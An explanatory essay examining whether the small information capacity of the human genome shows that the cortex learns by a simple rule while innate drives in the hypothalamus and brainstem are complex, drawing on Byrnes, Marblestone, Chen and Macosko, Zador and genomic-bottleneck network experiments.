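# Does genome size show that the cortex learns by a simple rule and that innate drives are complex?

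## The argument and the background it needs

The human genome, the set of DNA instructions a person inherits, holds far too little information to list the connections of a human brain one by one. Several researchers conclude that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet on which perception, language and planning depend, must owe most of its detailed wiring to experience. What a person inherits for the cortex may therefore be a fairly compact learning procedure. Most of the brain detail that the genome does specify would then lie in smaller, deeper structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which supply hunger, pain, reflexes and much else that is too dangerous for an animal to learn by trial and error. On this view, the part of the brain that people most associate with intelligence has the simpler inherited design, and engineers would find it easier to imitate than human drives.

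### Neurons, genes and brain regions

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when the signals add up to enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called an axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, small junctions where the pulse typically causes the first cell to release chemicals that excite or inhibit the next. A neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses of varying strength. Many change strength with use, and most neuroscientists think this is the main way a brain stores what it learns.

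A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell can make a particular molecule, usually a protein. Almost all the cells of a body carry the same genes, but each cell uses, or expresses, only some of them. Neurons that express different genes can have different receptors, chemical messengers and surface proteins. Neuroscientists group neurons with similar patterns of gene expression into cell types. These types matter for wiring because the genome specifies connections through general rules, such as "cells with protein A form synapses on cells with protein B", rather than neuron by neuron. Such a rule treats all the cells of a type alike unless their position or time of birth distinguishes them.

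In mammals, most of the cortex has six layers, and different areas deal with sight, hearing, movement, language and so on. The hippocampus, at the cortex's inner edge, is necessary for new memories of events. The striatum, deep in each hemisphere, helps to select actions and changes in response to reward. The pallidum is beside it and receives much of its output. The cerebellum sits at the back of the head, below the hemispheres, and contributes to coordination and timing. The thalamus, near the centre of the brain, passes signals between the senses, the cortex and other regions. The hypothalamus, a small region just beneath the thalamus, regulates temperature, thirst, appetite and hormones, and takes part in sexual and social behaviour. The brainstem connects these regions to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heart rate, arousal and many reflexes. It also contains the superior colliculus,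 a second visual system that turns the eyes and head towards sudden events.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses swallowing as an example of an intricate reflex. A circuit in the lower brainstem activates dozens of muscles in a precise order. It has to adjust to breathing, so that food stays out of the airway, and to what the mouth and stomach contain. Chen and Macosko count swallowing as one of hundreds of such patterns.

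### What a learning system starts with

A spam filter that learns from its user illustrates the main terms. The filter keeps a number for every word, adds up the numbers for the words in a message, and moves the message to the junk folder if the sum is high. These numbers are its weights, and they correspond to the strengths of synapses. The architecture is the fixed plan of what feeds into what, which in this filter means that words feed into a sum and the sum feeds into a decision. The reward signal is the user's response to that decision, such as moving a good message out of the junk folder or leaving a bad one there. The learning rule uses this signal to update the weights, for instance by shifting each word's weight slightly in the direction that would have avoided a mistake. The size of the shift is a hyperparameter, a setting that can differ between two filters with the same learning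 rule. The initial weights are the weights before the first message arrives.

An email filter that starts with random weights sorts no better than chance at first. If it starts with weights learned from a million other mailboxes, it works immediately, but its maker has to ship a long list of numbers with the program. Much of the dispute about the cortex is over whether the genome encodes anything like that list.

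An animal has no outside user to judge its behavior. Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, argues that a piece of steak carries no reward in itself and that circuits inside the brain assign value to its fat, salt and warmth. He makes this point in an essay on cell types, excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation, and credits it to Andrew Barto, one of the developers of reinforcement learning (learning from reward). Here, an innate drive means a genetically specified source of this internal reward or aversion, such as hunger, pain or the need for company.

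### Learning from scratch

The argument's central idea comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes proposes that large parts of the brain start out producing signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He offers the hippocampus as a familiar case, since the ability to recall events does nothing for an animal until it has stored some. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum are also elaborate forms of memory that start out empty.

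A system can start with an empty memory without being a blank slate. According to Byrnes, the genome supplies the learning rule, the architecture, the hyperparameters, and the procedure that computes outputs from what the system has learned so far. Some hyperparameters change with age, or from moment to moment under chemical signals such as acetylcholine. None of this has to be simple. Byrnes notes that the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still count as learning from scratch. He doubts that it does, but the possibility means that evidence for learning from scratch is not by itself evidence for a simple rule.

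A system can learn from scratch without learning from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and naturalists would rightly call the song innate, even though a learning system had acquired it.

Byrnes's idea of a learning system is also narrower than plasticity, the general capacity of neural tissue to undergo lasting change. A circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins. That change lasts, but the circuit behaves like a counter, with a single adjustable quantity in an otherwise fixed mechanism. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned, and corrects them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this takes perhaps eight adjustable numbers. A learning system in his sense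 may adjust millions and would probably do better if it were larger, whereas it is hard to see what enlarging a fight counter would mean. He accepts that there could be borderline cases, but reports that the cases he meets fall clearly on one side or the other.

The word "start" is a weak spot in the definition. Byrnes acknowledges that learning can begin in the womb, perhaps from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina. A reader commenting on his essay asked whether a brain counts as initialised when the first synapses form, when the surplus ones have gone, or at birth. Construction and refinement overlap, so any answer looks arbitrary. Byrnes replied by asking whether, if someone eventually writes a program that does what the cortex does, and for the same reasons, that program might learn from scratch. The reader found this conceivable but still expected real brains to take shortcuts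 that evolution provides. Byrnes's reply keeps the idea intact, but it replaces a claim about newborn tissue, which an experimenter could hope to check, with a claim about which kind of program best explains the cortex.

### The two subsystems and the line between them

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the learning subsystem. It consists of the cortex, the striatum and its extensions, and the cerebellum. He uses "cortex" broadly, to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala (a structure important in fear). He calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It produces some behaviour directly. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects straight to a brainstem circuit for running away. The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem its rewards and other teaching signals.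 Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and formerly worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, explains in an essay for *Asterisk* that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because the steering parts of their brains reward different things. The learning parts of the two brains have much the same structure.

Byrnes assigns more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume to the learning subsystem and less than 10 percent to the steering subsystem. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent and the cerebellum about 10, so "more than" depends on rounding. Volume measures the amount of tissue, and the whole argument depends on this being a poor guide to how much inherited information a region needs.

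Byrnes has moved the boundary once, in July 2024. Before then, he counted the entire telencephalon (the cortex, striatum and pallidum) and the thalamus as learning from scratch, which brought the total to 96 percent. He removed the pallidum because parts of it seem to him to be an extension of the brainstem's arousal system, while other parts could fall on either side depending on where one draws the edge of a learning algorithm. He also removed the thalamus because, although one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's computations, it has other functions too. He still expects small exceptions on both sides of the boundary.

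The correction makes little difference to the volume of each subsystem. It matters more to the argument about cell types, because the pallidum is one of the regions where Chen and Macosko report the greatest diversity, and they too place it in the steering subsystem. Counting it there strengthens the contrast between the two subsystems. Byrnes's stated reasons concern anatomy and function rather than cell counts, so there is no sign that he drew the boundary to fit the result, but any comparison of the two subsystems depends on this choice.

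### The argument in seven steps

Pulled together from several authors, the argument runs as follows.

1. The genome cannot list the wiring of the cortex. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) puts the shortfall for the human cortex at five to six orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000 to a million.
2. So the detailed content of the cortex, meaning its fine connections and their strengths, comes from learning.
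3. The cortex repeats one plan across areas that do very different jobs, an idea known as cortical uniformity. Its learning rule is therefore compact, with local differences in hyperparameters and architecture.
4. Innate behaviour needs circuits that form correctly without learning. The genome has to address the neurons in them by the molecules they express, and that calls for many cell types.
5. Cell types are concentrated below the cortex, in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and some neighbouring regions, according to whole-brain atlases of the mouse.
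6. So most of the brain detail that the genome specifies is there.
7. So the cortex is easier to reverse-engineer than the innate drives, where reverse-engineering means learning enough about how a part works to build something that does the same job.

Step 4 is the least familiar of these. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel was puzzled that a reward should need its own kind of cell. Marblestone gave the example of an innate flinch, in which an animal recoils when something small, dark and fast moves towards its body and its skin prickles. For this to work in an animal that has never met a spider, certain neurons in the visual part of the brainstem have to connect to certain others that produce the flinch. He thinks the genome most likely arranges this by having the two groups make matching proteins, so that a synapse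 forms where they touch. Each further reflex or drive needs more such protein labels. A learning network needs few because its structure repeats, just as the code for an eight-layer artificial network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. Marblestone does allow that evolution could use some other special wiring rule instead of special cell types.

The seven steps are not equally secure, and the word "so" marks different kinds of inference. The move from step 1 to step 2 assumes that detail comes either from an explicit list or from experience, but a genome might also hold short rules that generate a great deal of useful wiring. Given Byrnes's 50,000 algorithms, step 3 also needs the premise that the cortex is uniform. Step 6 treats the number of cell types as a measure of inherited information. Step 7 shifts from how much the genome specifies to how much work a researcher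 would have to do, but even a short rule can be very hard to discover.

### Who holds which view

No single author defends all seven steps in this form. Byrnes relies on genome size only in passing. He finds it hard to believe that a genome of less than a gigabyte specifies the exact connections of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations, so he infers that those connections are random at small scale. Randomly mixed signals are useless until something downstream learns to use them. He also cites cortical uniformity and the behaviour of newborns, which some researchers attribute almost entirely to structures below the cortex. By his own account, though, most of his confidence comes from having spent years trying to explain facts of psychology and neuroscience under these assumptions without hitting a dead end. That experience gives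 him a reason to keep going, but it is a weaker reason for anyone who has not followed the attempt. On step 7, he argues that a learning algorithm is far simpler to recover than the contents of a trained network, but he refuses to predict whether recovering the brain's algorithm will take five years or a hundred.

Marblestone comes closest to making the argument from genome size. Patel suggested to him that a small genome makes sense if evolution mostly wrote reward functions, each about a line of code. Marblestone agreed, and described a compact specification for the learning part alongside a long list of special-purpose code for spiders, friends, mothers and mates. He calls the cell atlases "some evidence" for this. His interest in step 7 comes from following AI research. He writes in the *Asterisk* essay that the field has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules but has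 barely explored training signals. But he also told Patel that nobody knows what the cortex is computing.

Chen and Macosko supply the cell-type half of the argument. They compare the steering subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax codes and compliance checks, where a programmer has to write out every special case. The conclusion of *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* comes closer to step 7 than anything else in print. It says that researchers who study the cortex or cerebellum can look for shared circuit principles, while those who study the steering subsystem must characterise thousands of cell types exhaustively. The agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it might seem, because their views are not independent. Chen and Macosko say that Byrnes inspired the subsystem idea and helped with the writing, and they thank Marblestone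 for conversations. Marblestone draws his theory from Byrnes and his evidence from Chen and Macosko's atlas work.

A similar contrast appeared in emotion research long before the atlases. In *The Seven Sins of Evolutionary Psychology* (2000), Jaak Panksepp and Jules Panksepp criticised evolutionary psychologists for proposing many special-purpose modules in the human cortex while neglecting the emotional systems below the cortex that humans share with other mammals.

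These psychologists include Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who hold that natural selection equipped the mind with many specialised mechanisms. Byrnes expects them to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and cites the fifth chapter of Pinker's book *The Blank Slate*. He calls his own survey of opinion a caricature, and says he is unsure how far he is from the mainstream, since few neuroscientists ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. His opponents also include people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the view that evolution gives the cortex useful initial weights, much like the spam filter that works on its first day. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally, since O'Reilly explicitly endorses a cortex that learns from scratch. Byrnes thinks *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms,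 comes closest to his own division.

Anthony Zador, who named the "genomic bottleneck", draws a different conclusion from the mismatch between how much information a genome can carry and how much a list of a large brain's connections would need. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice dig the burrows of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. Since the genome cannot hold the full wiring diagram, Zador concludes that it holds a compressed version, in the form of rules that produce highly structured connections before much learning has taken place.

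Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as one case and never considers that the cortex might differ radically from the brainstem in how it learns. The complaint is partly justified. One of Zador's examples is the defensive response of mice to a looming shape overhead, which Byrnes traces to the brainstem, and an innate behaviour with its circuit there is no evidence about the cortex. But Zador also discusses the hippocampus and a face-selective area of the cortex, both of which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. Zador sees in each an innate scaffold that experience fills in. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight. Byrnes can reply that the scaffold is architecture, or that the preference comes from below the cortex.

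## How much information the genome can carry

Byrnes and Zador disagree about what the cortex inherits, but both accept step 1, that the genome cannot list the cortex's wiring. Such a list would take nearly a million times as much information as the genome can hold. The genome is also too small to list the wiring of the neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, which include those of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so genome size alone cannot distinguish the two subsystems.

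### The size of the genome

DNA is a chain built from four chemical units called bases. Choosing one of four takes two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each base fixes its partner on the opposite strand, so a pair counts only once. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and its capacity is therefore

3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits,

or 775 megabytes at eight bits to the byte. People inherit two copies, one from each parent, but the copies differ at only about one base in a thousand, so the second adds little.

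Much of this sequence seems to make no difference to the animal. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) aligned the genomes of 240 species and looked for positions that had changed less than random mutation would predict. Geneticists call such positions constrained. They change little because carriers of harmful mutations leave fewer descendants. For comparison, the team used old repeated sequences that probably have no function and so mutate freely. They estimate that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7 percent of the human genome, are constrained. At two bits each, that is 664 million bits, or 83 megabytes.

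The 83 megabytes could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the method works best on sequence that most mammals share. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023), a commentary on this work, cites an estimate that about half of all constrained DNA in placental mammals has a function only in particular lineages. It could be too high because a constrained position may tolerate two of the four bases, and then it carries less than two bits. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier estimate of about 253 million bases, or 63 megabytes. These differences are too small to matter when the quantities being compared differ by factors of thousands.

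The 775 megabytes are an upper limit on the information that DNA sequence can carry from parents to child. They are not an estimate of how much is used to build the brain, since the same DNA also has to produce a liver, a skeleton and an immune system.

### The wiring of the cortex

One could list the wiring of the cortex by numbering every neuron and recording, for each synapse, the number of the neuron that receives it. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports about 16 billion neurons in the human cortex. Each neuron's number takes 34 bits, because 34 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 17 billion cases.

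For the number of synapses, Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues (2003), in *Aging and the human neocortex*, give roughly 150 trillion. Another count, *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, found an average of 164 trillion in the brains of five young men. With the lower figure, the list comes to

150 trillion × 34 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 640 terabytes. That is some 820,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, and nearly eight million times the capacity of its constrained part.

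A more efficient code would shorten the list. The order in which a neuron's 9,000 targets are listed doesn't affect its wiring, and a code that ignores the order would remove about 12 of the 34 bits per synapse. Cortical neurons also make many of their connections nearby. If every target were among the nearest 100,000 cells, the two reductions together would leave about five bits per synapse. The list would still be more than 100,000 times too long for the genome, and it would not include the strength of any synapse. Uncertainty about the number of neurons matters even less. Herculano-Houzel mentions other estimates of 21 to 26 billion for the cortex, and 26 billion would add one bit to each entry.

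*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* estimates a gap of five to six orders of magnitude from rounder numbers, at least 10¹⁵ bits for the cortex and about 10⁹ for the genome. The more detailed calculations give a gap in the same range. Zador's slides, *Critique of Pure Learning*, which have nearly the same title as his paper, compare a petabyte with a gigabyte. His underlying figures are in bits, so both amounts are eight times too large, but their ratio is correct.

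The genome has 6.2 billion bits and the cortex has 16 billion neurons. Even if the entire genome were devoted to the cortex, there would be less than one bit per neuron, or one bit for every 24,000 synapses.

### A worm whose wiring would fit

*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* uses the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as the contrasting case. The worm has 302 neurons, and their connections are nearly the same in every individual. A grid showing which neurons connect to which needs 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The worm's genome has roughly 100 million base pairs and can hold about 200 million bits, so the grid would take up less than one part in two thousand of it. A list of each neuron's targets would be shorter still, since Zador counts only 7,000 synapses and nine bits are enough to identify one neuron in 302.

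This shows that the worm's genome is large enough to hold a wiring diagram, but not that it contains one. The worm could equally well grow its nervous system from rules about which kinds of cell connect to each other.

The human genome is about 31 times as large as the worm's, but the human cortex alone has some 53 million times as many neurons as the whole worm. If each neuron made 1,000 synapses, the human genome could list the connections of only about 330,000 neurons, even if it encoded nothing else.

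### The same sum outside the cortex and cerebellum

Herculano-Houzel gives 86 billion neurons for the human brain, 69 billion of them in the cerebellum. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the number outside the cortex and cerebellum at 0.7 billion. Researchers obtained these counts by breaking up brain tissue in a detergent that leaves the cell nuclei intact, then counting nuclei in samples of the liquid.

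The number of synapses on these 0.7 billion neurons is harder to find, but the genome could not list the connections even if each neuron made only one. Naming one neuron among 0.7 billion takes 30 bits, so that list would come to 21 billion bits, more than three times the genome's capacity. At 1,000 connections per neuron, the list would be about 3,400 times the genome's capacity. *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has*, an entry in BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, gives an average of 7,000 for the cortex. At that number, the list would be about 24,000 times the genome's capacity.

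| | Worm | Human cortex | Human brain outside cortex and cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 16 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Connections | 7,000 | 150 trillion | 0.7 trillion (assuming 1,000 per neuron) |
| Bits to name one neuron | 9 | 34 | 30 |
| Bits for the whole list | 63,000 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| Capacity of the genome in bits | 200 million | 6.2 billion | 6.2 billion |
| List divided by genome | 0.0003 | 820,000 | 3,400 |

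The last column does not match the steering subsystem exactly. *All brains are made of this* explains that the "rest of brain" in these counts combines the brainstem, the striatum and the diencephalon, which is mainly the thalamus and hypothalamus. Byrnes assigns the striatum to the learning subsystem, so his steering subsystem has fewer than 0.7 billion neurons. Even if only one in a hundred of these neurons belonged to the steering subsystem, a list of their connections, at 1,000 per neuron, would still be about 26 times too long for the genome.

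So the genome cannot list the wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem either. Yet Byrnes, Marblestone, and Chen and Macosko all hold that these regions, which make up the steering subsystem, contain circuits that work without practice, such as the one for swallowing. Those circuits must therefore come from rules much shorter than a list of connections. This means that wiring too large for the genome to list need not be learned, so the size of the genome is no reason to rule out innate circuits in the cortex.

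The shortfall is about 240 times larger for the cortex, which a defender of the original argument could cite. With 1,000 connections per neuron, the genome has one bit for every 113 synapses outside the cortex and cerebellum, compared with one for every 24,000 in the cortex. Rules for the cortex would therefore have to generate much more wiring per bit, which favours either more repetition or more learning there. But an instruction to build a circuit a million times is barely longer than an instruction to build it once, so the larger shortfall may reflect little more than the larger number of neurons.

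Small circuits are a partial exception. The constrained part of the genome could hold about 7,000 grids of the worm's size, so it has room for an explicit diagram of a reflex that needs only a few hundred neurons. A diagram of connections between cell types instead of individual cells, which is the kind Chen and Macosko have in mind, would be even smaller.

### A ceiling on arbitrary wiring

*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* says in its abstract that the genome is too small to specify "an arbitrary brain circuit". The word "arbitrary" is essential. A string of *n* bits can select one of at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so with the egg and the environment held fixed, human-sized genomes can select at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion different brains. The code that ignores order gives around 2 to the power of 3.3 × 10¹⁵ possible cortical wirings, so genomes of this size can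 specify only a tiny fraction of them.

However, the actual cortex is not a random draw from those possibilities. The paper's example is the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which fits in a few words and produces a grid of any size. Similarly, a short computer program can print the first billion digits of pi, although they look patternless and would fill a large file.

The relevant quantity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest specification of something, given a fixed way of decoding it. If *D* is the decoder and *x* is the wiring, then

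L_D(x) = the length of the shortest string *p* for which D(p) = x.

A list of every connection in the cortex would take 5.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, but another description of the wiring could be far shorter. The calculation therefore compares an upper limit on what the wiring needs with an upper limit on what the genome provides. It shows that the genome cannot contain the list, but not how much of the cortex a set of rules could specify, so step 2 does not follow. One of Zador's slides makes a similar point, that the wiring of the brain at birth is much less complex than it appears.

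### The egg as decoder

A common objection to such calculations is that the genome doesn't build an animal alone, so the missing information might come from elsewhere. The genome starts inside an egg full of working machinery, its products obey physical laws that DNA doesn't have to encode, and the embryo grows in a structured environment.

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), a geneticist and a computer scientist, give the fullest treatment of the question in *The Genomic Code*. They propose that the genome encodes a generative model, which is a compact set of variables and a way of turning them into new examples of a type. They reject the comparison of the genome to a blueprint because no part of the DNA corresponds to a particular part of the body the way a line on a plan corresponds to a wall.

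Their analogy is the variational autoencoder, a kind of artificial neural network. Its encoder reduces a picture, say of a horse, to a short string of numbers, and its decoder turns the numbers back into a picture. Training adjusts both parts until the output resembles the input. Because the numbers are too few to store each picture, the network has to capture what horses have in common, and the decoder can then produce pictures of horses that were not in the training set. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the string of numbers, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder.

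Unlike the artificial decoder, the embryo builds new decoders as it grows. When a cell's descendants become different types, they contain different proteins, which bind to different stretches of the same DNA. Much of development then happens through physical processes that need no instructions, such as proteins folding, membranes pulling tight and cells sticking together. The genome only needs to constrain these processes so that they usually produce a viable animal.

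In terms of description length, the objection is about the choice of decoder. A string that produces a horse in one decoder may produce nothing in another, and a decoder that already contained the complete wiring of the cortex could reproduce it from a single bit. Ellerman (2021), in *Generative Mechanisms*, gives Noam Chomsky's theory of language as another example of a code and a mechanism that implements it. In that theory, the child already has a mechanism for grammar, and fragments of speech only have to select among the grammars it allows. The objection is therefore right that 775 megabytes are not a complete specification of a human being. A reader who had only the DNA sequence and knew nothing about cells or chemistry could not work out what it makes.

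This does not mean that the egg contains a list of connections. Physics is the same for worms and humans, so it cannot alone account for the differences in their wiring. Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome controlled the egg's proteins and the chemical marks on its DNA. These are mostly not an independent store of information. A list of neural connections would take about 10¹⁵ bits, and it is hard to see where in the egg they would be stored.

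Zador uses Dolly, the cloned sheep, to argue that the genome encodes almost everything an individual inherits. Scientists put the nucleus of a cell from a white-faced breed into an egg from a black-faced breed, and the lamb had a white face. This is good evidence that the differences between breeds are in the nucleus, but weaker evidence about how much the egg contributes in total, because the experiment could not reveal the effects of anything the two breeds' eggs have in common.

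Mitchell and Cheney accept that the genome and the egg could be counted together as the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part. That would change what counts as the model but would not remove the bottleneck. They also give no figures for how much the genome and the egg each contribute, and they list the contribution of self-organising physics among their open questions.

The seven steps leave out molecular noise as a source of detail. Molecular processes are noisy, and genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up in almost identical conditions. Noise can fill in any number of connections without the genome specifying them. Those connections are not useful in themselves, but they count towards the enormous length of the list. Byrnes's account of the cerebellum's granule cells relies on this kind of wiring.

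Mitchell and Cheney's picture also makes step 6 harder to state. The same proteins serve in many parts of the embryo, most genetic variants affect several traits, and most traits depend on many variants, so no particular set of megabytes is reserved for the hypothalamus. The claim that most of the specified detail is there has to mean something like "leaving the hypothalamus and brainstem out of a description of the brain would shorten it more than leaving out the cortex." That claim is meaningful, but researchers cannot check it by dividing up the DNA. The number of cell types in each region is a stand-in for it.

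### The gene-shortage dispute

The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux discussed this mismatch in *Neuronal Man*, published in French in 1983, long before Zador named it. He was struck by how little the number of genes increases between mammals whose brains differ greatly in complexity. He proposed that genes direct the growth of surplus synapses, and that activity then stabilises some of them while the rest disappear. Some of this activity arises spontaneously before birth, so his theory does not require all the selection to depend on experience of the outside world.

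Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, argued in *Human Natures* (2000) that humans have too few genes to control much more than the general outlines of behaviour. He called this a "gene shortage", comparing the roughly 100,000 genes that biologists then expected to find in humans with the 100 trillion or more synapses in a human brain. Later counts reduced the number of protein-coding genes to about 20,000, which seemed to make the shortage worse.

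The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004) that a gene resembles an if-then line in a computer program. The "if" is a stretch of regulatory DNA that determines when and where the gene is active, and the "then" is the protein it produces. Because genes switch other genes on and off, a small number can act in a great many combinations, and one gene can help build many structures. Marcus compared the genome to a compressed image file, which stores a procedure for rebuilding the picture instead of a value for every pixel.

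Marcus is right that the number of genes is a poor measure of how much information the genome can carry. Twenty regulatory genes that could each be on or off would allow more than a million combinations. An argument that starts from 20,000 genes also leaves out most of the DNA that natural selection has preserved. Christmas and colleagues could individually identify 101 million constrained bases, and 80 percent of them lie outside the sequences that code for proteins.

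The comparison with a program also has limits. Mitchell and Cheney describe a set of genes in the bacterium *E. coli* that fits Marcus's scheme well, since the genes become active only when the sugar lactose is present and glucose is absent. But they add that this case is unusual, because most genes vary between low and high activity rather than switching on and off, and their activity fluctuates at random. A large network of such genes therefore behaves less like a series of logical instructions than like a landscape with valleys into which cells tend to settle.

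Combinations don't raise the limit either, because the rules that determine which combination occurs in which cell have to be in the same 6.2 billion bits or in machinery that the egg supplies. Marcus's reply refutes Ehrlich's inference that having few genes means having little innate behaviour, but it applies to every part of the brain. A compressed program could specify circuits in the cortex as well as in the brainstem, provided that the wiring it produces is useful before any learning. Zador and his colleagues set out to test this condition with artificial networks.

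## Whether a small genome can still encode a prewired cortex

Step 2, that the detailed content of the cortex comes from learning, is in doubt if a short set of rules can wire a cortex that works before it has learned anything. It is easy to write a short rule that creates many connections. In *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings*, Barabási and Czégel (2021) give every neuron a barcode of ones and zeros. Five digits allow 32 different neurons. The rule "every neuron whose code begins 101 connects to every neuron whose code begins 110" picks out four neurons on each side and creates 16 connections. If each code had ten more digits, the same rule would create nearly 17 million. Finding a short rule whose wiring performs a task is harder.

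### A digit reader that works before training

In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Anthony Zador looked for such rules using two kinds of artificial network. A large "phenotype" network corresponds to the brain and performs the task. A small "genomic" network corresponds to the genome and generates the large network's weights.

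The first task was to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. The phenotype network had 784 input neurons (one per pixel), 800 neurons in a middle layer and 10 output neurons (one per digit). It had 636,010 adjustable numbers, almost all of them weights. With random weights, the network got 10 percent of the digits right, which is no better than chance. After ordinary training, it got about 98 percent right.

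Each neuron has a label of ten binary digits. For an input neuron, five digits encode its row and five its column, in a code where adjacent rows or columns differ by a single digit. The middle-layer neurons are numbered from 1 to 800. The genomic network takes the labels of a sending and a receiving neuron and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair fills in the whole phenotype network. The team compares each digit of a label to a molecule that a neuron may or may not carry on its surface, so the genomic network corresponds to rules about which molecules go together.

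Training alternates between the task and the compression:

1. The phenotype network practises on 10,000 images, which changes its weights.
2. The genomic network trains to reproduce those weights from the labels. It is too small to store them all, so it has to find regularities.
3. The weights that the genomic network generates replace the ones that the phenotype network learned.
4. The phenotype network practises again from this new starting point.

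The team repeated the cycle 500 times. The objective in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* has two terms:

J(G) = E₀(G) + λH(G).

Here *G* is the genomic network, E₀ is the error of the phenotype network before any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much weight size gets relative to error. In practice, the team chose a size and then reduced the error as far as it could.

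When the genomic networks had 1,973 numbers in total, 322 times fewer than the phenotype network, the digit reader was right 94 percent of the time as soon as it was assembled. With 613 numbers, a 1,038-fold compression, it was still right about 79 percent of the time. Both scores are for images not used in training.

The team then shuffled the generated weights, which kept the same mix of strong and weak connections but changed where they were. Accuracy fell to chance, so the network's initial skill had depended on how its connections were arranged. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual. It learned from scratch in Byrnes's sense, because it started with no skill at the task, but it benefited from the mix of connection strengths it had inherited.

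When the images showed clothing instead of digits, in the same format, a network that started with the digit weights learned somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The team suspects that both tasks are too easy to require learning anything general about images.

### Photographs, video games and a running animal

For a harder test, the team used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures of things such as aeroplanes, cars and cats. The phenotype network had nine layers and was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters across the whole image. The team built this design in, so the genomic networks did not have to encode it.

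| Task | Numbers in the phenotype network | Numbers in the genomic networks | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour pictures | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

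With further training, the compressed image network improved along the same curve as a network with random initial weights, but it began further along that curve. It started out better because of its inherited weights, but they did not make it learn faster.

This time the weights did transfer. On photographs of house numbers, a network that started with the compressed picture weights learned as quickly as one that started with the full set, despite having 92 times fewer numbers in the compressed version. When the team transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the training images with the compressed weights, compared with 4.8 with the uncompressed weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights. The early layers had evidently learned features that many images share, while the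 last layers were specific to the original ten categories.

The method also worked for networks that learn from reward. A network of 3.3 million weights, compressed about 3,500-fold, played the video game BeamRider very well from the start. A simulated cheetah controlled by a network of only 6,092 weights, compressed 4.9-fold, ran from its first attempt. Ordinary training often produced strange ways of moving, such as gliding on its back, but the compressed networks all ran normally. When gravity was raised by half, the compressed networks started badly but adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones.

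### How much of the cortical gap this covers

A list of the cortex's wiring is about 820,000 times too long to fit in the genome. The 322-fold compression of the digit reader is about 2,500 times too small to close that gap, and the best result for BeamRider is about 230 times too small. The BeamRider result does roughly match the 3,400-fold compression needed for the brain outside the cortex and cerebellum.

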